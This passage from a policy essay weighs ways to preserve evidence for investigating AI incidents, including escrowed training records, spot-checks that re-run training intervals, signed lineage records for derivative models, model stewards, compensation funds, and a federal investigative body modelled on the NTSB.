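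The legal objections are harder to meet than the objection about cost. Training data often contains personal information, and keeping it for years may conflict with people's right to have it deleted. It also contains copyrighted works, whose owners might object to another stored copy or use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Developers therefore have reasons to delete their data even if storage is cheap. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A penalty for destroying records would reduce the incentive to delete them, but it would not deter a company that is closing anyway. It would also be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the country.

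#### Depositing the records with a third party

The author suggests requiring developers to deposit an encrypted copy of their training records with an independent organisation before releasing a highly capable model. The organisation would open the copy only after a serious incident. Businesses already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for the source code of suppliers that might fail.

The deposit should begin with what outsiders can't find elsewhere, such as the fine-tuning examples, the grader, the reward scores and a few checkpoints. For ordinary web text, a list of addresses and digital fingerprints would take less space and avoid storing another copy of copyrighted work. But web pages disappear, so investigators might be able to confirm that a document was in the data without being able to read it.

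To protect trade secrets, investigators could search the records on the organisation's machines and take away only their findings. But the organisation would be an attractive target for thieves, and it would need money to keep operating after the developers it served had closed. Developers might pay a fee in advance, with public funding for small companies and universities. The organisation might have to store a Chinese developer's records in China, and a foreign court could then need the Chinese government's approval to see them.

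A developer could also deposit false records. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that could expose some of them. Whoever trains a model saves its state at regular intervals and commits to this record in a way that makes later changes detectable. A committee then picks intervals at random, repeats the training for them, and checks that the results match the record within a set margin.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the committee repeats 100 of them, using about 1% of the original computing. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is about 64%. If it falsified only one, the chance is 1%. This check would be much better at exposing a largely invented history than a single hidden change. The committee would also need access to the data, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating sections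 in a data centre that both sides trust. It estimates that this could be feasible in one to six years, but warns that more than one training record might lead to the same weights.

Honest developers might benefit from a deposit. If Upstage had deposited its logs and checkpoints before it was accused of copying another model, they would have been even stronger evidence that it had not, because it could not have altered them afterwards.

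#### Signed lineage records

Buytaert would make distributors responsible for provenance, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists provenance registries as a possible safeguard. A platform could require a signed record for each derivative uploaded. Each entry would cost very little, but platforms would have to build and maintain the system.

A signed record can still be false, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that even an accurate list of training data isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. The author would therefore add a spot check in which the platform compares a derivative's weights with those of its declared parent. This could reveal a falsely declared parent but not undisclosed training data.

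Signed records raise few copyright or trade-secret problems if they leave out the training data itself. Privacy is a bigger concern, because hobbyists may not want to publish their names. The platform could keep those names confidential unless it receives a lawful request for them. People who want to hide a model's origin could still share it on a site that doesn't require these records, perhaps in another country.

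#### Someone to answer for abandoned models

Another of the author's own suggestions is that each widely used model should have a named steward to take over if the developer closes or stops maintaining it. The steward would keep a copy of the weights, receive fault reports and publish warnings on the official page. Nobody took on these duties for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though Comfy-Org preserved a copy. A nonprofit foundation or the hosting platform could act as steward for many models at once.

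A steward would not need the training data, so this measure avoids most of the privacy, copyright and trade-secret objections. But few organisations would volunteer as stewards if they inherited the developer's liability, so the law would have to make them liable only for their own conduct. Developers could pay for the service when they release a model, with an exemption for small or little-used models. A steward abroad would be less useful to a court, but it could still publish warnings.

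Stewardship would not compensate an injured patient. This author suggests compulsory insurance for companies that sell high-risk products built on AI models, and a fund for victims when neither the deployer nor the developer can pay. The fund could collect a levy from commercial deployers and hosting services, whose income is easier to measure than the number of downloaded copies. The levy would spare hobbyists and cover foreign models through the local businesses that use them.

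Insurers might charge less to a company that kept its logs and used a model with deposited records. But with few past claims, they would struggle to set a fair price, and high premiums could push small companies out of the market. An insurer that demanded access to users' conversations would also create a privacy problem. A compensation fund could make investigations less common, because a victim who has been compensated has less reason to sue. The fund should therefore require a basic investigation before making larger payments.

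#### A public body that can compel evidence

In a September 2026 article for The Guardian, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want it to be able to compel documents and testimony, examine AI systems with its own staff, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They would limit investigations to clearly defined incidents, protect certain confidential information by law, and give one agency priority to avoid duplicate inquiries.

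The Hugging Face break-in shows why they want this power. In August, U.S. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI replied by pointing to its own reports and the work of METR and Redwood. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. Alabama's attorney general had the power to issue a subpoena and did so (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

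Other proposals would provide parts of such a system. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Moran's office, describes a federal bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation from The Future Society, a policy organisation, for a legal right of access to incident data. It also describes Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. The evaluators could see training records before anyone deleted them, but only at companies the rule covered.

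Investigations would be expensive. Even METR and Redwood's narrow inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model credits. A public body would need its own computing power, especially if it wanted to repeat part of a model's training. Small companies might struggle to answer its requests, so the body could offer them technical help and investigate only serious incidents.

Proposals differ on whether investigators should also be able to order changes. The NTSB can only recommend them, and in September 2026 it rated the aviation regulator's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations after a fatal collision near Washington as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would avoid this weakness by giving a government agency the power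 to make AI providers carry out its recommendations, along with access to everything it needs for a root-cause analysis.

That would combine two roles that aviation keeps apart. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It also cites a proposal to separate incident reporting from liability, so that companies are less afraid to report. But fully separating reporting from liability could leave an injured patient without evidence. A reasonable compromise would let courts use the factual records but not the investigators' conclusions about cause. It would also require a separate regulator to answer each recommendation by a deadline.

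With an open-weight model, investigators would often have to start with the deployer and the hosting platform, since the developer may be abroad or gone. They would need to act before those companies routinely deleted their logs. An early order to preserve the input, system prompt, settings and exact weights file would at least let investigators reproduce the incident, even if they could recover the training records only if copies had been deposited.
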